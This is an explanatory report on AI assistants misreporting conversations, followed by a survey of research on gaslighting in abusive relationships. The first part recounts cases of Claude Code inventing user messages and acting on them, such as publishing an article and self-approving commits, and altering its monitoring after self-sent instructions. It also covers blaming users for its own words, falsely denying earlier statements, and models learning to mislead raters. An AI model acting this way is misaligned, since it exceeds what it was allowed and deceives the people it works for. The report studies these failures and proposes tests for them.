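*The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (Dwyer, 2026) describes two cases from late January 2026. In the first, Dwyer, a programmer, asked Claude to preview a draft article and list its five worst typos or errors. Claude found five, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It treated this as Dwyer's instruction and published the article with the typos in it. When Dwyer asked whether it had really done that, Claude answered, "Ha, no that was your message!" It then offered to fix all five errors, and did.

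In the second case, Claude had failed to complete a search for cheap flights and asked whether to run it again. It then answered its own question as if it were Dwyer. The answer included thanks, a comment on one of the fares and a promise, which Dwyer had not made, to check the missing routes by hand.

Dwyer had switched off the checks that make Claude Code ask for permission before it acts, so it could publish on the basis of the approval it had invented. Many readers blamed that choice. In an April follow-up, *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), Dwyer replied that giving an agent too much access and confusing who said what are separate problems. The argument is sound, because tighter permissions would have limited the damage but would not have stopped Claude from misreporting who wrote the message.

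The follow-up collects cases from other users. In a screenshot from Reddit, Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too", referring to an expensive AI chip, and then said the user had given the instruction. Another user, nathell, shared a full transcript in which Claude asked "Shall I commit this progress?" and took its own question as the user's approval. (In programming, to commit changes is to record them in a project's history.) The full transcript is stronger evidence than a screenshot because readers can check what came before and after.

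Similar reports came from people working independently of Dwyer. *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes Claude Code sending itself messages labelled as the user's while it monitored the training of AI models unattended. Some of the messages told it to monitor differently, and it complied. The post reports this behaviour in both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. In *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, a user of the coding tool Cursor reports that Claude Opus 4.7 offered several options and then acted on a reply, "I choose B", which the user never sent. The false reply was timestamped 9:25 a.m. on 27 May 2026.

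Most of these reports describe an agent inventing a message and acting on it. Only Dwyer's typo case and the Reddit case clearly include the agent telling the user that the message was theirs. Sometimes Claude admits the mistake when questioned. In March 2026, one LessWrong commenter interrupted Claude after it had approved its own proposal to commit some changes, and objected, "I didn't type that". Claude agreed that the message only appeared to come from the user, and said it would disregard it. therealjhuber's *When Your AI Pair Programmer Starts Making Sh\*t Up* describes a related case in which Claude reported a security attack during a coding session. The user chose a response and then asked whether the attack was real. Claude replied that it had invented the attack, and that it had searched the session's files to make sure. It is unclear why Claude concedes in one session and blames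 the user in another, and these accounts are too few to show which is more common.

The reports are also a poor guide to which company's models do this most. Most involve Claude, but Dwyer was writing about Claude and readers responded with their own Claude stories. Some told Dwyer of similar trouble with other models, including on ChatGPT's website. Bensen, whose terms for this kind of error appeared earlier, has deposited transcripts of attempts to elicit it from several models. Other researchers can check the transcripts, but because Bensen was trying to produce the error, they don't show how often it happens in everyday use.

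Dwyer suspected the software around the model rather than the model itself, and some readers disagreed. Anthropic does not appear to have published an explanation. The closest thing to one is an engineering post in which Anthropic traces forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices in Claude Code to a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning. Claude continued working with less and less record of why it had chosen its course. Losing its own reasoning doesn't explain how an approval came to be attributed to the user.

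When several people share an assistant, it can also credit one person with another's words. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on such situations, found reports of assistants linking information to the wrong participant. Voice assistants sometimes mistook a nearby or similar-sounding speaker for the main user, and the bystander's remark changed a request in progress. The assistant might later tell the main user that they had asked for something another person in the room had said.

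### Changed meaning in rewrites and summaries

An assistant can also misrepresent a user's message when rewriting it, by keeping most of the words but shifting the meaning, as in Liu's email about the meeting with a teacher. In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this as "sneaking", which they define as changing the meaning or intention of the user's text during a task such as summarising or rephrasing. Sneaking is one of the benchmark's six "dark patterns", or manipulative design practices, which also include sycophancy and favouring the developer's own products.

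The researchers wrote example prompts designed to bring out each behaviour, had language models generate more like them, and reviewed the results. They put 660 prompts to 14 models, none newer than 2024, and took one reply to each. Three of the tested models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) also judged every reply, including their own, and human experts reviewed samples to check the judges' accuracy. Sneaking was the most common of the six patterns, occurring in 79% of the relevant conversations on average. Its rate ranged from 52% for GPT-4o to 94% for two Gemini 1.5 models. Sycophancy was the least common, at 13%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest average across all six patterns, but its rate of sneaking was 84%.

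The figure of four out of five texts comes from adversarial prompts, which the researchers wrote to provoke the behaviour, so it does not show how often assistants distort texts in ordinary use. There was no matching set of ordinary requests for comparison. Summarising also involves leaving things out, so the result depends heavily on where a judge draws the line between a shorter text and a changed one. Kran and colleagues used three models from different companies as judges to reduce bias, but all three could draw that line in the same place. The benchmark does establish that models from all five companies tested will alter a user's meaning under some conditions.

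A rewrite that changes the user's meaning isn't necessarily misattribution, since the user can compare it with the original and reject it, but people may accept it. Saumure and Meyer, in *Do We Write What AI Tells Us To?*, asked participants to write an opinionated message and then showed them a ChatGPT revision that was more positive or more negative than the original. The revisions substantially influenced what people wrote. Because the slant was part of the experiment, the study doesn't show how often assistants slant a text unprompted. But if a user sends the altered version, the changed opinion goes out under their name.

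Summaries of conversations are closer still to the problem, because they state who said what. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) classifies errors in summaries of conversations between a person and an assistant. It has separate categories for crediting a statement to the wrong speaker, reporting something that nobody said, putting turns in the wrong order, and changing the meaning, which includes turning a question into a statement. Suppose the user with the benefits form had asked, "Is it due on 31 March?" A summary that reads "The user said the form is due on 31 March" would contain that last error. If the software then replaced the original messages with the summary, as happens in some long conversations, the assistant could tell the user that the date had come from them.

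### What a test of false denial would need

There appears to be no benchmark that measures how often an assistant falsely denies a statement still visible in its context. Tests of resistance to pressure look similar but don't measure this. For example, *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) includes instructions for an AI judge to grade conversations in which the user holds a false belief. The judge passes the assistant's last reply only if it maintains the correct position.

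The benefits form is due on 14 March, but the assistant first said 31 March. Under those instructions, the reply "Yes, I told you 31 March earlier, and that was a mistake. The form is due on 14 March" passes because it gives the correct date. The false reply "I didn't give you 31 March. I have given 14 March throughout" passes for the same reason. If anything, the judge is more likely to mark down the honest reply, because its instructions list "I was wrong" among the signs of capitulation.

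A test of denial would have to score what the assistant says about the conversation separately from what it says about the world. The simplest way is to ask about the conversation directly: "Did you tell me earlier that the form was due on 31 March?" A grader can then check the reply against the transcript, whatever the real deadline is.

It would also need false claims about the conversation as well as true ones. Otherwise, a sycophantic model that agrees with every accusation would get a perfect score. In half of the trials, the user might correctly say that the assistant gave 31 March, and in the other half the user might say that it gave 30 April, a date nobody had mentioned. The test could then report two rates:

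false denial rate = true claims the assistant denies ÷ all true claims

false admission rate = false claims the assistant accepts ÷ all false claims

A model that always agrees would score 0% on the first and 100% on the second, and a model that always denies would score the reverse, so only a model that checks what was said earlier can score near zero on both.

In a test of whether an assistant denies its own words, the first answer should be one the model generated. Researchers often type the assistant's earlier lines themselves to save effort, which the software allows. But if they insert the line "The form is due on 31 March" and the model later says it never wrote that, the denial is literally true, even though the line is labelled as the model's. Inserted lines would still be useful as a second condition, because comparing the two would show whether models treat text they wrote differently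 from text that is only labelled as theirs.

Reinterpretations are harder to score than flat denials. A reply such as "When I wrote 31 March I was referring to the end of the month in which forms are due" makes no false statement about which words appeared. Someone has to judge whether the original message could have meant that, and judges will differ. In the repair study, two people marked whether replies to 100 unsolvable problems mentioned any problem with the question. Their agreement was 0.79, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Judging what an earlier message could have meant is subtler, so a benchmark would need clear written criteria and probably more than two readers per reply.

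Much the same design could test for misattribution, using questions such as "Which of us first mentioned 31 March?" and, for longer accounts of a conversation, the error categories from *DIAL-SUMMER*. The test should include both short and very long conversations, since readers told Dwyer that the problem tends to appear as the context window fills up. For coding agents, the testers would also need the exact text that reached the model, including the label on every message. If the software had already labelled Claude's instruction to deploy as Dwyer's, "that was your message" was false according to the transcript but correct according to the context Claude received.

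## What causes an assistant to misreport its own conversation?

When an assistant writes "I never said that", the model is generating a plausible continuation of the context it received, as it does for any other reply. The denial may be false because the software left out or altered something the user saw, or because the model mishandled a complete context. Researchers have studied several of these faults separately, but nobody appears to have traced each denial in a real collection to the fault that produced it, so matching causes to behaviours takes some inference.

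### Text that the model never received

Chat services handle a full context window differently, and some show the user more than others. On paid Claude plans with code execution switched on, Anthropic automatically summarises older messages, and the only sign may be that Claude appears to be "organizing its thoughts". OpenAI's version for developers carries earlier material forward in a form that people can't read. *Chat history compression*, the documentation of a smaller platform, describes a visible marker in place of the summarised messages. If the summarising fails, that platform drops the older messages. According to Dartmouth's *Chat Compaction*, users of the university's chat service can view and edit the summary.

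The benefits form shows how an accurate summary can lead to a false denial. Early in a long chat, the assistant says that the form is due on 31 March. Later, in its reply about documents, it gives the correct date, 14 March. The user then pastes in two years of bank statements, a tenancy agreement and several drafts of a covering letter, which fill the context window. The software summarises the conversation and includes the line "The user is preparing a benefits form due on 14 March." This line is true, and more useful for finishing the form than a history of both dates. The message with the wrong date is still on the user's screen but no longer in the context.

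The user scrolls up, notices the first date and writes, "But you told me 31 March." The model receives this message with a record in which 14 March is the only date. It replies, "I didn't give you 31 March. I have given 14 March throughout." A person who had read only the same text could honestly write that. But the reply denies something that is in the full transcript, and the denial is persuasive because 14 March is the correct deadline.

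The reply still claims too much. If the context opens with a summary, the model has grounds to answer that it can't see the original messages. If the software has dropped old messages without leaving a note, the model may have no sign that anything is missing.

The companies' own documentation shows that software removes and rewrites text. It is unknown how many denials this causes, and it doesn't explain the best-known cases. Bing was referring to its earlier message when it claimed that it "meant to say" a different year, and ChatGPT correctly told Husk that it had said three e's, so both models evidently still had the disputed text.

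Some of what users see on screen may never enter the assistant's context. Liberman (2026), in *Conversational common ground*, describes opening the Claude app in the summer of 2026 and seeing a notice that Anthropic's model Fable 5 was unavailable. Claude was asked when that would change and answered as if the question were about Fable, the video game. A reader suggested that the notice was part of the app's interface and that Claude had never received it. This is a guess, and Claude may instead have received the notice and misread the question. If the reader is right, a user who complained "but you just told me it was unavailable" would have been quoting the app, and Claude would have had no record of the words.

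A different model can also take over partway through a conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a guide for developers, describes switches that the developer's own code doesn't make. For example, routing software may choose another model, or a fallback model may answer after the first one refuses. The new model receives the visible conversation, in which the earlier replies are labelled as the assistant's. If the user asks, "Why did you tell me 31 March?", the new model may not have written that reply, but answering "I didn't write that" would still be wrong, because the user is talking to the assistant, and the assistant did give that date. There are no published figures on how often denials follow a switch.

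An assistant can also misreport a conversation when all of it is in its context. Myung (2026), in *Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction*, had nine models pick out the date, time and party size from requests for a restaurant table. When the request came in a single message, GPT-4o got all three details right every time. In longer conversations, where users changed their minds, chatted or mentioned other people's bookings, it did so 86% of the time. Across the models, the date was most often wrong. The models sometimes replaced a detail of the user's own booking with one mentioned nearby, such as the time of a friend's reservation.

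The models in that test are old, and the average size of the drop is uncertain. Myung's main results give an average drop of 86% for the longer conversations, but the paper's significance test gives 92%. Even so, the models made these errors with all the text available. An assistant that mixes up two bookings in this way could attribute to the user a time that the user mentioned only for someone else. The same kind of mistake could also lead it to change a date from one reply to the next.

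### Discarded reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they reply. Any record of why an assistant gave 31 March is probably in that reasoning. Until recently, it was usually left out of the context once the turn was over. With earlier Claude models, Anthropic's software automatically ignored reasoning from previous turns, according to AWS's *Extended thinking*. OpenAI does the same by default for its models released before GPT-5.6.

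When a user asks one of these models "Why did you say 31 March?", the context contains the answer but not the reasoning behind it. The model can only come up with a reason that fits the words. "I was referring to the end of the month in which forms are due" may be such a reason. Discarded reasoning could well explain why an assistant accepts its earlier words but changes what they meant. It can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT did this with the tequila in November 2022, when it had no separate reasoning to lose.

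In April 2025, after testing a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3, the non-profit research lab Transluce suggested that the model might be inventing accounts of its earlier work because it could no longer see its reasoning. This was one of several hypotheses. The model had claimed to have run code that it had no means of running. It had also given a user a number that it said was prime, and when the user showed that it wasn't, the model blamed a copying mistake. A proper test of the hypothesis would compare the same model's replies with and without the old reasoning.

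The Claude Code bug of spring 2026, which made Claude forgetful, had a similar effect by accident. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the company meant to clear old reasoning only once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. Anthropic had also lowered Claude Code's default level of reasoning from 4 March to 7 April, which probably caused some of the users' complaints in that period. The episode is good evidence that a model becomes less consistent when it loses its reasoning. It is only weak evidence that this loss makes a model deny what was said earlier, because the post doesn't mention false accounts of earlier turns.

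Discarded reasoning may matter less in future. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models receive their earlier reasoning by default, and newer Claude models can use theirs if the developer's software sends it back. Reasoning can still be lost when the model changes. OpenAI leaves out old reasoning when a conversation moves to a different family of models. Anthropic says that when a Claude model refuses a request, none of the permitted fallback models can read its reasoning, so the fallback model answers without it.

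The reasoning that users can see causes a separate misunderstanding. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, any reasoning text that developers receive from Claude, and can show to their users, is a summary written by a different model. The model that writes the answer never receives this summary. Suppose a user later quotes a line from it back to Claude, such as "The form seems to be due on 31 March". Claude may correctly reply that it never wrote those words, even though they appeared on the screen as its own thoughts.

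### Confusion about who is speaking

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models infer who wrote a piece of text more from how it sounds than from its label. This could help explain why coding agents misattribute messages. In Dwyer's typo case, the instruction to leave the errors and deploy sounds like something a programmer would type to an assistant, so a model could attribute it to Dwyer even if it was labeled as coming from another source.

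The connection to Dwyer's case is still a guess, because nobody has published the labelled text that Claude received, and the label may have been wrong. Speaker confusion doesn't explain why Claude generated a user's message. It also explains less about the benefits form. Either side could have written "The form is due on 31 March", so the style of the sentence gives a model little reason to attribute it to the wrong speaker.

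### Disowning words in the assistant's own turns

Developers can write one of the assistant's earlier turns themselves, as with the knock-knock joke in OpenAI's guide, or write the start of a reply and have the model finish it. Researchers call both practices prefilling, and use them to test whether a model can distinguish text it generated from text written by someone else.

Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which researchers showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. They replaced the model's answer with a random word, such as "bread", then asked whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident. Claude typically called it an accident, which was correct, since it hadn't chosen the word.

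The researchers then took a pattern of internal activity they had recorded for the idea of bread and added it while Claude processed the text before the inserted word. Claude became more likely to accept "bread" as intended, and it made up an explanation for why the word had come to mind. Adding the pattern after the inserted word had no similar effect. Claude's answer therefore seems to depend partly on whether its internal state had been leading up to the word. If Claude had only been judging whether "bread" looked odd after the sentence, the timing should not have mattered.

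This is consistent with models keeping no memory between replies. To write a new reply, the model processes the earlier text again (or the software reuses saved results from last time), which recreates the internal state. The researchers tested 50 combinations of sentence and word on each model. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and the paper describes such abilities as highly unreliable. Claude's made-up reason for choosing a word it had not chosen is the more worrying result for users, because it shows that an assistant's reasons for an earlier answer can be fictional even when it accepts the answer as its own.

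*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger set of tests with longer insertions. The researchers generated 1,527 harmless either-or questions, such as whether the model prefers indie or blockbuster games. For each model, they kept the questions it answered the same way in all seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite answer and asked the model whether any of its earlier text had come from someone else. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed the insertion in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where the text was, and never disowned text the researchers hadn't changed.

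Claude often drifted back to its usual preference without recognising that anything was wrong. In one version of the test, the researchers inserted a complete earlier reply favouring blockbuster games, and the user then asked for a final answer. In the paper's example, Claude picks indie games without mentioning the change. In 28% of these trials, it abandoned the inserted preference but still identified the inserted reply as its own. To a user, this could look like an unacknowledged reversal. The same could happen outside an experiment, for instance when a second model with different tendencies takes over a conversation.

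The results most relevant to denial come from Wang and colleagues, who asked models whether they had written the assistant's turns in records of AI agents fixing software. Some models, notably Gemini and GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim successful work than failed work. Claude Opus 4.6 answered "not me" almost every time, even for most of the successful work it had done itself. Missing or inserted messages can't explain its denials of its own work, because the text was in the context and the model had written it.

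Small formatting details also affected the answers. The testing software had added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a clue to who had written the messages, and removing the tags changed the results substantially.

Claude Opus 4.6 did much better in another test. The researchers replaced single turns in ordinary conversations and asked 14 models how likely it was that a given turn had been tampered with. Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.80, which means it would rate a replaced turn as more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the score depends only on how a model ranks the turns, so a model could get a perfect score and still wrongly disown its own turns by rating every turn as probably tampered with.

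In these tests, unlike in an ordinary complaint, the researchers raised the question of authorship themselves and usually made the models choose between "me" and "not me". When they only asked the models to continue a conversation, the models almost never objected to a replaced turn, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did. A user's accusation might have the same effect as the researchers' question, since it also casts doubt on what the assistant wrote. There is some evidence for this, since warning models in advance about possible insertions helped them catch more of them but also led them to disown more text that nobody had touched. Nobody seems to have tested whether an angry user's accusation does the same.

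### What training rewards

The way companies train their models may help explain why one assistant insists on its version of a conversation through several objections while another apologises for a mistake it never made. Missing text can explain why an assistant gets the history of a conversation wrong, but it doesn't explain either of these behaviours.

After a model has learned from large amounts of text, developers train it further on ratings. People or other models compare possible replies, and the training makes the preferred kind of reply more likely. Raters can't always check the facts, so their choices partly reflect how a reply sounds. Agreement is pleasant to read, and a fluent defence can look like expertise, so raters may prefer either one to a plain admission of error.

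Experiments support each half of this explanation. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that people tended to prefer replies that matched the user's views. Both people and the models trained to predict their ratings sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic reply over a correct one. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024) studied people who had only a few minutes to judge a model's answers. After RLHF, which is training on human ratings, the model was better at convincing them that it was right, but it wasn't right more often.

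Shapira and colleagues found that models give in about as readily when the user won't see the answer. This is weaker evidence against this explanation than it seems, because a model could keep a habit it learned from ratings even when there is nobody to please. The finding is better evidence of how models behave now than of how they came to behave that way.

Some training uses automatic checks of the answer instead of ratings. Like the grading instructions discussed earlier, a check that tested only for the correct deadline would miss a false denial that gave the right date, so training on it would not discourage such denials.

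The introspection paper provides more direct evidence that later training affects what models report about themselves. It compares released Claude models with unreleased versions that had the same initial training but were then trained not to refuse requests. Some of the older released models were reluctant to take part in the tests, and the unreleased versions did better. Training could plausibly affect a model's account of a conversation in the same way.

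There is fairly strong evidence that training causes capitulation, but much weaker evidence that it causes denial. Wen and colleagues' subjects judged answers to exam-style questions and programming problems, not a model's false account of what it had told them earlier. A more convincing experiment would train two copies of a model, reward only one for admitting its errors, and count the false denials each produced.

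### What a user can tell from the reply

A user who reads "I didn't give you 31 March" can scroll up to check whether it is true, but can't reliably tell from the wording why the model wrote it. The model may no longer have the earlier message, or it may have the message and wrongly deny writing it. A confident tone doesn't help tell these causes apart, because a model relying on a summary that mentions only 14 March can also sound sure.

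Asking the assistant why it made the mistake is unlikely to reveal the cause, because the explanation is another reply generated from the same context. For example, the assistant might say, "That message must have dropped out of my context." This could be correct after hundreds of pages of text, but it would sound just as reasonable in a chat of six short turns, where it is almost certainly wrong.

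If an assistant's reply accurately quotes an early message that the user hasn't repeated, the assistant had access to that message or to a faithful summary of it. Failing to mention the message is less informative, because the assistant may have lost it or merely overlooked it. Myung's results show that models overlook details even in complete conversations.

The circumstances of a chat are a better guide to the cause of an error than the assistant's reply. If the chat is very long, or a notice shows that the service has summarised it, the model is more likely to be missing earlier text. If the chat has switched to another model, the assistant is more likely to be explaining an answer it didn't write. If the chat is short and a single model has handled all of it, the text was almost certainly available, and the model probably misused it.

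## How does research on coercive control describe the distortion of reality?

Researchers who study domestic abuse usually treat gaslighting as part of coercive control, a sustained pattern of behavior that one person uses to dominate another, often a partner. A false account of yesterday's argument is harder to resist when the person giving it also checks their partner's phone, controls the money and decides who may visit.

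### A pattern of control

The best-known account of coercive control comes from Evan Stark, an American sociologist who co-founded an early shelter for battered women. Stark's book *Coercive Control* (2007) brought together decades of feminist research and activism, as Rathus notes in an article on abuse in relationships between women. Stark thought violence was only part of the pattern. In a passage from the book quoted in Veteran Feminists of America's *Evan Stark Obit* (2024), Stark describes the main means of control as "the micro-regulation of everyday behaviors", such as how women dress, cook, clean and care for their children.

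*Coercive Control*, Stark and Hester's (2019) review of later research and law, repeats the book's central definitions. Coercion is the use of force or threats to make someone do something or stop them from doing it. Control is less direct. One partner exploits the other, deprives them of what they need to live independently and sets rules for them, so that they obey even without being threatened. Stark called the combined result a "condition of unfreedom", which victims experience as being trapped.

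*The Sociology of Gaslighting* (Sweet, 2019) describes a relationship in which these methods worked together. Adriana, aged 22, had a boyfriend who told his friends to watch her at school. Whenever they lost sight of her, he accused her of sneaking off with other men. He questioned her by phone every night, which left her too tired to go to school the next morning. When she woke up, she had to call him so he could check that she was at home and approve her clothes. He also told her that her memory couldn't be trusted. The monitoring let him check whether she obeyed his rules, and her exhaustion kept her away from people who might have contradicted him.

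Fear can sustain such a pattern without any physical violence. *How Does Barbe-Bleue Subjugate His Wives?* (Duque-Sánchez, Schubert and colleagues, 2026), a review of 31 articles, describes victims who constantly watch their own behaviour because they fear being shouted at, humiliated or ignored.

Stark and Hester discuss a study that tried to separate the effects of control from those of violence. It covered 965 separated couples in Arizona whom a court had ordered to attend mediation. A quarter of the women reported coercive control "a lot" or "all the time", while a tenth reported moderate or high physical abuse. Among the women who reported forced sex, escalating violence or threats to their lives after the separation, 80% had experienced moderate to high control during the marriage but little or no physical violence. This suggests that a history of little or no violence doesn't reliably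 indicate safety. The 80% figure doesn't show how much control raised the risk, because that also depends on how many of the other women had the same history.

Describing abuse as separate incidents can also distort what happened. Kelly and Westmarland, whose interviews Stark and Hester discuss, found that abusive men in counselling treated their violent acts as unconnected. This helped them present the violence as "not that bad" and blame their partners for the couple's problems. By contrast, the most prominent features of abuse in health surveys of women are its frequency, its duration and the number of forms it took. A man could therefore admit every assault and still give a misleading account of the relationship by treating the assaults as unconnected.

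### From *Gas Light* to a theory of gaslighting

The word "gaslighting" comes from Patrick Hamilton's 1938 play *Gas Light*, which George Cukor filmed in 1944. In the film, Gregory isolates his new wife, Paula, and tries to drive her into an institution so that he can steal her fortune. When Paula notices the gaslights in their house dimming and brightening, Gregory insists that she is imagining it.

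Sweet writes that Barton and Whitehead introduced the term "gaslighting" to medicine in a 1969 *Lancet* paper on involuntary hospitalisation as a form of abuse. A few psychotherapists used it over the next two decades, and Robin Stern's self-help book *The Gaslight Effect* made it popular in 2007. Stern described gaslighting as "mutual participation" and advised victims to begin by recognising their own part in it. Sweet objects that this makes victims responsible for solving the problem and ignores the social conditions that make gaslighting possible.

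Sweet, a sociologist, defines gaslighting as attempts to make an intimate partner seem or feel "crazy", which give everyday life a "surreal" quality. Her theory draws on interviews with 43 women from domestic violence support groups in and around Chicago. Many of the tactics the women described were small. Emily's ex-husband stole her keys so that she couldn't leave the house, then insisted she had lost them "again". Ebony's partner stole her money and told her she had lost it through carelessness. Jenn's ex-boyfriend lied about the colour of the shirt he had worn the day before.

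The lie about the shirt seems to have had no purpose except to confuse Jenn. Stealing the keys also kept Emily at home, and the word "again" made one false accusation sound like evidence of a lasting fault. Several women told Sweet that they preferred physical abuse to this treatment and sometimes provoked physical attacks. One of them, Maria S., believed that an attack would confirm that she was being abused.

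Sweet's main argument is that gaslighting does serious harm when the abuser can exploit social inequality. For example, the stereotype that women are irrational makes people more likely to believe a man who calls his partner "crazy". Susan, a Black woman of 32, was telling police about an assault when her boyfriend asked her, with fake concern, whether she was "blanking out". The police had come so often that they no longer believed her. Other abusers exploited women's fear of deportation. Delma's husband invented stories about immigration officers looking for her in the neighbourhood, and she shut herself in the house, away from people who could have told her the stories were false.

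These interviews show how inequality can make an abuser's story harder to escape, but they can't show that gaslighting is harmless without inequality. All 43 women described some degree of gaslighting, so Sweet couldn't compare them with women on whom the tactics had failed. The interviewer also raised the subject, telling the women that others had described being called "crazy" by their partners and asking whether they had experienced the same.

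Sweet cites a 2014 survey of 2,500 callers to the US National Domestic Violence Hotline to show that gaslighting is common. In the survey, 73.8% said a partner had deliberately done things to make them feel as if they were going crazy or losing their mind. Just over half said a partner had threatened to report them to the authorities as "crazy". Sweet interprets the first figure as the share of callers who had experienced gaslighting. But someone could answer yes because of relentless insults, even if the couple never disagreed about what had happened. The callers had also sought help for abuse, so the figure is weak evidence of how common gaslighting is in relationships in general.

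Sweet's theory applies to close relationships, romantic or not, in which one person has power over the other. In one of the article's examples, an imaginary professor takes a student's ideas and then tries to convince the student that the ideas were the professor's own. Sweet rejects the claim that a president can gaslight a whole country, because the public can check facts and answer back. Sweet's later Scientific American article, *How Gaslighting Manipulates Reality*, is less strict. It cites the argument that it was "structural gaslighting" to tell people George Floyd died of existing medical conditions after they had watched a police officer kill him.

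### What the research literature describes

*Defining Gaslighting in Gender-Based Violence* (Adair, 2025) is the most detailed review of how researchers use the term. Adair searched academic databases for work published up to the end of September 2024 that contained a word beginning with "gaslight", a term for violence or abuse, and a word such as "definition" or "concept". The search found 845 records, and the reference lists of key articles supplied 22 more. Removing duplicates left 792, reading the titles and abstracts reduced these to 184, and a closer reading left 97.

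The final set contained 81 published articles and books and 16 unpublished dissertations. Adair included a dissertation only if it gave an explicit definition of gaslighting. Adair screened the records alone and didn't formally assess their quality, because the purpose was to compare definitions. The table shows how many records described some of the main tactics and outcomes:

| Tactic or outcome | Records |
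|---|---|
| **What the perpetrator does** | |
| Distorts reality or perceptions | 74 |
| Misrepresents a situation | 60 |
| Denies or dismisses abuse | 58 |
| Makes the victim feel crazy, or calls them crazy | 56 |
| Blames the victim or reverses roles | 45 |
| Manipulates memory | 41 |
| Minimises, normalises or justifies abuse | 41 |
| Isolates the victim | 25 |
| Repeats the manipulation over a long period | 19 |
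| **What happens to the survivor** | |
| Disrupted perceptions or sense of reality | 54 |
| Self-doubt or loss of confidence | 50 |
| Feeling unstable or doubting their sanity | 45 |
| Disrupted memory | 33 |
| Distress, anxiety or depression | 21 |
| Isolation | 18 |

The review's counts are more reliable than its percentages. The total is 96 records in the abstract and 97 in the main text. The review also lists the 74 records on distorting reality as 67%, but 74 out of 97 is 76%. These errors don't change the order of the tactics.

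A bigger problem is that the table counts publications, not people. A commentary that repeats someone else's definition counts as much as a study of many survivors, and 31 of the 97 records are commentaries or reviews. So the figure of 41 for manipulating memory doesn't mean 42% of abusers do it. The low figure for repetition also doesn't mean most gaslighting happens only once, because researchers who already think of abuse as a pattern may see no need to mention repetition separately.

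Some tactics also overlap with outcomes. Adair's definition of the most common tactic, distorting reality, includes making survivors doubt their perceptions, and the quotation illustrating it describes a woman struggling with her sense of reality and of her own actions. That struggle is an outcome, so the count of 74 probably includes some records that describe the victim's confusion more clearly than anything the abuser did.

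One study quoted in the review found that memory was among the most pervasive targets, with partners accusing survivors of cheating or stealing when the survivors knew they had done neither. Duque-Sánchez and colleagues use the term "narrative control" for a related tactic, in which the abuser manages what an event means. When a woman tries to discuss what happened, her partner changes the subject to something that puts her at fault, or presents himself as the victim. They report gaslighting in "practically all" their selected articles, but only 13 of the 31 explicitly discuss abusers' psychological tactics, so the phrase may refer to those 13.

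### Why the definition includes an effect

Adair argues that a definition of gaslighting should include both the perpetrator's tactics and their effect on the victim. If denial alone were gaslighting, the term would cover many ordinary disagreements, because two people can honestly remember a conversation differently and each deny the other's version. The effect alone would not be enough either, since illness or lack of sleep can also make people doubt their memory.

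Adair defines gaslighting as an attack on a person's capacity to know and understand the world. This definition makes no assumption about the perpetrator's intentions, which researchers dispute. In a dissertation, *They're out to take away your sanity*, Hailes similarly calls gaslighting a "uniquely epistemic form of harm", meaning that it damages someone's ability to know things. Hailes warns that the term could become almost meaningless without a clearer definition and better evidence. Hailes and Goodman published a qualitative study of gaslighting by intimate partners under the same title in 2023.

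Some cases are hard to classify if the definition of gaslighting requires that victims come to doubt themselves. Adair quotes a woman who started recording arguments because her partner kept claiming that she had said things she hadn't, and denying things he had said. When he went away for a weekend, she had time to listen to the recordings. She said she *knew* his claims were false, so it is unclear how far she had begun to doubt herself. If she hadn't, her partner's behavior would not meet the definition, even though he used the tactics of gaslighting.

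Adair partly allows for such cases by noting that some survivors resist. Eight records describe resistance, and four mention tools such as recordings. Another quoted study places survivors on a continuum from complete self-doubt to complete resistance. Some begin to resist at a turning point, such as hearing their partner lie to a child. Sweet's definition covers these cases more easily because it requires only an attempt to make the partner seem or feel "crazy", whether or not the attempt harms them.

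### How people learn to doubt themselves

Klein, Li and Wood (2023), in *A qualitative analysis of gaslighting in romantic relationships*, collected written accounts from 65 people who believed that a romantic partner had gaslighted them. Klein explains in an article for SPSP, a professional society of psychologists, that the researchers found the participants through Reddit and Facebook. Their average age was 29, and 48 were women, 14 were men and three were non-binary.

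Most of these relationships began with "love-bombing", meaning unusually intense affection, often with large gifts and extravagant plans. All the participants said that their partners had insulted or demeaned them, often in ways that implied the participants had a weak grip on reality. The participants couldn't predict when a partner would be affectionate or angry. Many said that the partner had tried to keep them away from friends and family. When asked what had helped them recover, participants most often mentioned spending time with other people.

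According to McGill University, where Klein is a doctoral student, the researchers found that gaslighters wanted to avoid responsibility for bad behaviour, such as infidelity, or to control what the victim did. Victims felt a diminished sense of self, became more guarded and trusted other people less. The evidence for the effects is stronger than the evidence for the motives, because participants could report their own feelings but had to infer what their partners wanted. The study also couldn't include people who never questioned a partner's false account, because all the participants already believed they had been gaslighted.

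In 2025, Klein, Wood and Bartz proposed an explanation of how gaslighting produces self-doubt. According to the abstract of *A theoretical framework for studying the phenomenon of gaslighting*, earlier explanations relied on psychodynamic ideas that nobody could prove wrong. The new theory treats gaslighting as a form of learning and uses the concept of prediction error, the difference between what a person expects and what happens. A large error is surprising, and people try to reduce such errors by changing what they believe.

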